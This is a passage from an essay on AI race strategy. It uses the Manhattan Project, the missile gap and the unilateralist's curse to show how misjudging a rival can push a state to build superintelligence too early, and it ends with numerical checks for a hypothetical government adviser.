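A calculation that finds no danger therefore doesn't reduce the danger to zero. If it has a 1 per cent chance of containing a serious mistake, and a mistake would leave a 1 per cent chance of catastrophe, the risk is one in ten thousand, far above either version of Compton's supposed threshold. Ord suggests asking one team to make the strongest case against going ahead, and another to analyse the problem independently. AI developers need such checks more than the physicists did. The physicists could calculate that burning air would lose energy faster than fusion produced it, but nobody can yet do a comparable calculation for a superintelligence.

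### After the German threat had gone

Many of the scientists on the Manhattan Project, the American atomic bomb programme, joined because they feared a German bomb. Ord thinks this was reasonable given what they knew. German leaders had committed to the research early, and German industry was strong enough to spend more on the V-2 rocket than the United States spent on the bomb.

Germany ended its bomb programme in 1942. The Federation of American Scientists (1994) reports that British atomic scientists learned by the summer of 1943 that Germany would not get the bomb, but that the Americans didn't accept what little the British told them. Bernstein and Cassidy describe how German scientists also misjudged the race, believing they were far ahead of the Allies until they heard about Hiroshima.

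In *Rotblat Account*, Joseph Rotblat explains why he left the Manhattan Project. In March 1944, he heard General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, say that its real purpose was to subdue the Soviet Union, then an American ally. Rotblat stayed because he couldn't rule out that the Germans would find a shortcut to the bomb, as he says in Underwood (2009), *Joseph Rotblat*. Late in 1944 he learned that the Germans had given up long before, and he sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve. The intelligence chief at Los Alamos insisted that he not tell his colleagues why he was leaving.

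According to the CERN Courier, few people at the laboratory questioned whether to continue. Rotblat found that the scientists' most common reason for staying was curiosity about whether their predictions would come true. Others hoped that the bomb would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, or feared for their careers.

Saving lives in the war with Japan was a serious but new reason to continue the bomb project. Japan lacked the resources to make a bomb, so American speed no longer protected anyone from an enemy who might build one first. The project needed a fresh judgement because the benefits and the people at risk had changed. In the adviser's case, if the rival gave up, her country would lead and get 90 per cent of the future under either option, so haste would add ten percentage points of risk without increasing its share.

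Better information about a rival can slow a race down or speed it up. Ord thinks some American scientists might have stopped if they had known that Germany had stopped. But he thinks that if the Germans had known in 1942 how the American project was going, they would very likely have expanded their own.

### The missile gap

In the late 1950s, many Americans believed that the Soviet Union was gaining a dangerous lead in intercontinental ballistic missiles. The Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny* reports that in late 1957 the CIA expected 100 Soviet missiles by 1960 and the US Air Force expected 500. By early 1960, the CIA had cut its forecast for the end of that year to 36. The Soviet Union had deployed two. Day's *Of myths and missiles* puts the real number during the controversy at four. The United States had at least as many missiles as the Soviet Union throughout.

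Better intelligence arrived in 1961, and in September American intelligence agencies made a "sharp downward revision" to their estimate of Soviet long-range missile launchers, to between 10 and 25, according to the US State Department's *Strength and Deployment of Soviet Long Range Ballistic Missile Forces* (1961). The head of Air Force intelligence dissented and estimated about 50, partly because he thought the Soviet Union's aggressive foreign policy indicated a substantial missile force. But a government with few missiles may also have reason to act boldly.

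Nikita Khrushchev encouraged the mistake. He boasted that Soviet factories turned out missiles like sausages, and told his son that the important thing was for Americans to believe in Soviet power. Some Americans gained from believing him. High estimates helped the Air Force as an institution and the Democrats in the 1960 election, though the Arms Control Association article warns that it is hard to be sure of anyone's motives.

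The CIA's *What was the Missile Gap?* calls the estimates "reasonable, although erroneous". That is a fair defence of analysts who had little evidence, but a weaker one of how politicians used their work, because for years the published comparisons set what the Soviets could build against what the Americans planned to build. In January 1960 the defence secretary, Thomas Gates, told Congress that he was giving it, for the first time, an estimate of what the Soviets would probably build. The Soviet threat was still real, and the 1961 evidence confirmed that the Soviet Union had about 250 to 300 launchers for shorter-range missiles, most of them within reach of Europe.

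The adviser's verdict is very sensitive to this kind of error. If her country really has a 60 per cent chance of leading under caution, but a frightening report leads her to believe the chance is 40 per cent, she will favour haste whenever *r* is below 0.52, rather than only when it is below −0.39.

*Why policy makers should beware claims of new ‘arms races’* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, 2022) counts the supposed AI race between the United States and China among such claims, but accepts that China and Russia are real threats. A co-author's forum post with nearly the same title quotes the article's warning against what the political scientist Charles Glaser calls suboptimal arming, a buildup that poorly matches a state's security environment.

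### When the most optimistic actor decides

A state might build superintelligence too early even if every state were honest and wanted the best for everyone. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider an initiative that affects many people and that any of several altruistic actors could undertake alone. If each actor relies on its own judgement, the initiative will go ahead more often than is best, because only one actor needs to underestimate the harm. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, compares this to an auction, where the winner may have paid more than every other bidder thought the item was worth.

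Suppose that five states could each build superintelligence, that doing so now would be a mistake, and that each has an independent 20 per cent chance of wrongly thinking otherwise. The chance that at least one goes ahead is about 67 per cent. If they voted and followed the majority, the chance of a mistake would be about 6 per cent. (If they all relied on the same misleading evidence, it would be 20 per cent either way.)

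Ord gives an example of such a vote. In March 1939, the physicists Leo Szilard, Edward Teller and Enrico Fermi met in New York to discuss whether to publish research on the nuclear chain reaction. Fermi wanted to publish, but the other two didn't, and he accepted the majority's decision. A vote like this is little use if someone outside the group can act alone. Szilard had also asked Frédéric Joliot-Curie's team in France to keep quiet, but they published in March and April. German officials held a secret meeting on fission on 29 April.

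Not everyone thinks the curse is a good reason to defer to others. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* stresses that Bostrom and his co-authors concede the historical record doesn't clearly support their principle of conformity. *Rational Unilateralists Aren’t So Cursed* argues that the curse doesn't apply to agents as such. An actor who knows that others have considered the same choice and held back can treat their restraint as evidence and become more cautious. A veto also has the opposite bias, because it lets the most pessimistic actor decide. But a wrongly delayed superintelligence can usually still be built later, while an AI takeover may be permanent.

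### Correcting the adviser's figures

Before she reports to her government, the adviser can test her own proposal for the same errors:

- Has anyone counted the rival's chips and data centres, or are people inferring its progress from its hostility? She should ask for the likely figure as well as the highest possible one.
- What would end the need for haste? She should write this down now, for example that the rival has fallen a year behind, and let somebody outside the project check it.
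- Who produced the estimates? She needs some from people whose budgets, shares or elections don't depend on the answer.
- Is her estimate of takeover risk lower than most other informed people's? If so, she should use the median until she can explain what they have missed.

She should ask advocates of caution the same questions. A company that has fallen behind can gain from a pause, officials who want a treaty can understate a rival's progress, and a delay can continue after its safety work is finished.

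Suppose the checks persuade her that the risk under haste is 28 per cent instead of 25, and that her country's chance of leading under caution is 55 per cent instead of 50. Haste then beats caution only if *r* is below about −0.11, which means she would have to think the rival's future worse than an empty one. Corrections of the same size in the other direction would raise the limit to about 0.57, and at *r* = 0.44 she would favour haste over caution. But at that *r* the equal split beats haste in both cases, because haste beats the split only if *r* is below about −0.02 in the first and 0.22 in the second. She can therefore recommend trying for the split before she knows which way her figures are wrong, if it has a reasonable chance of success.
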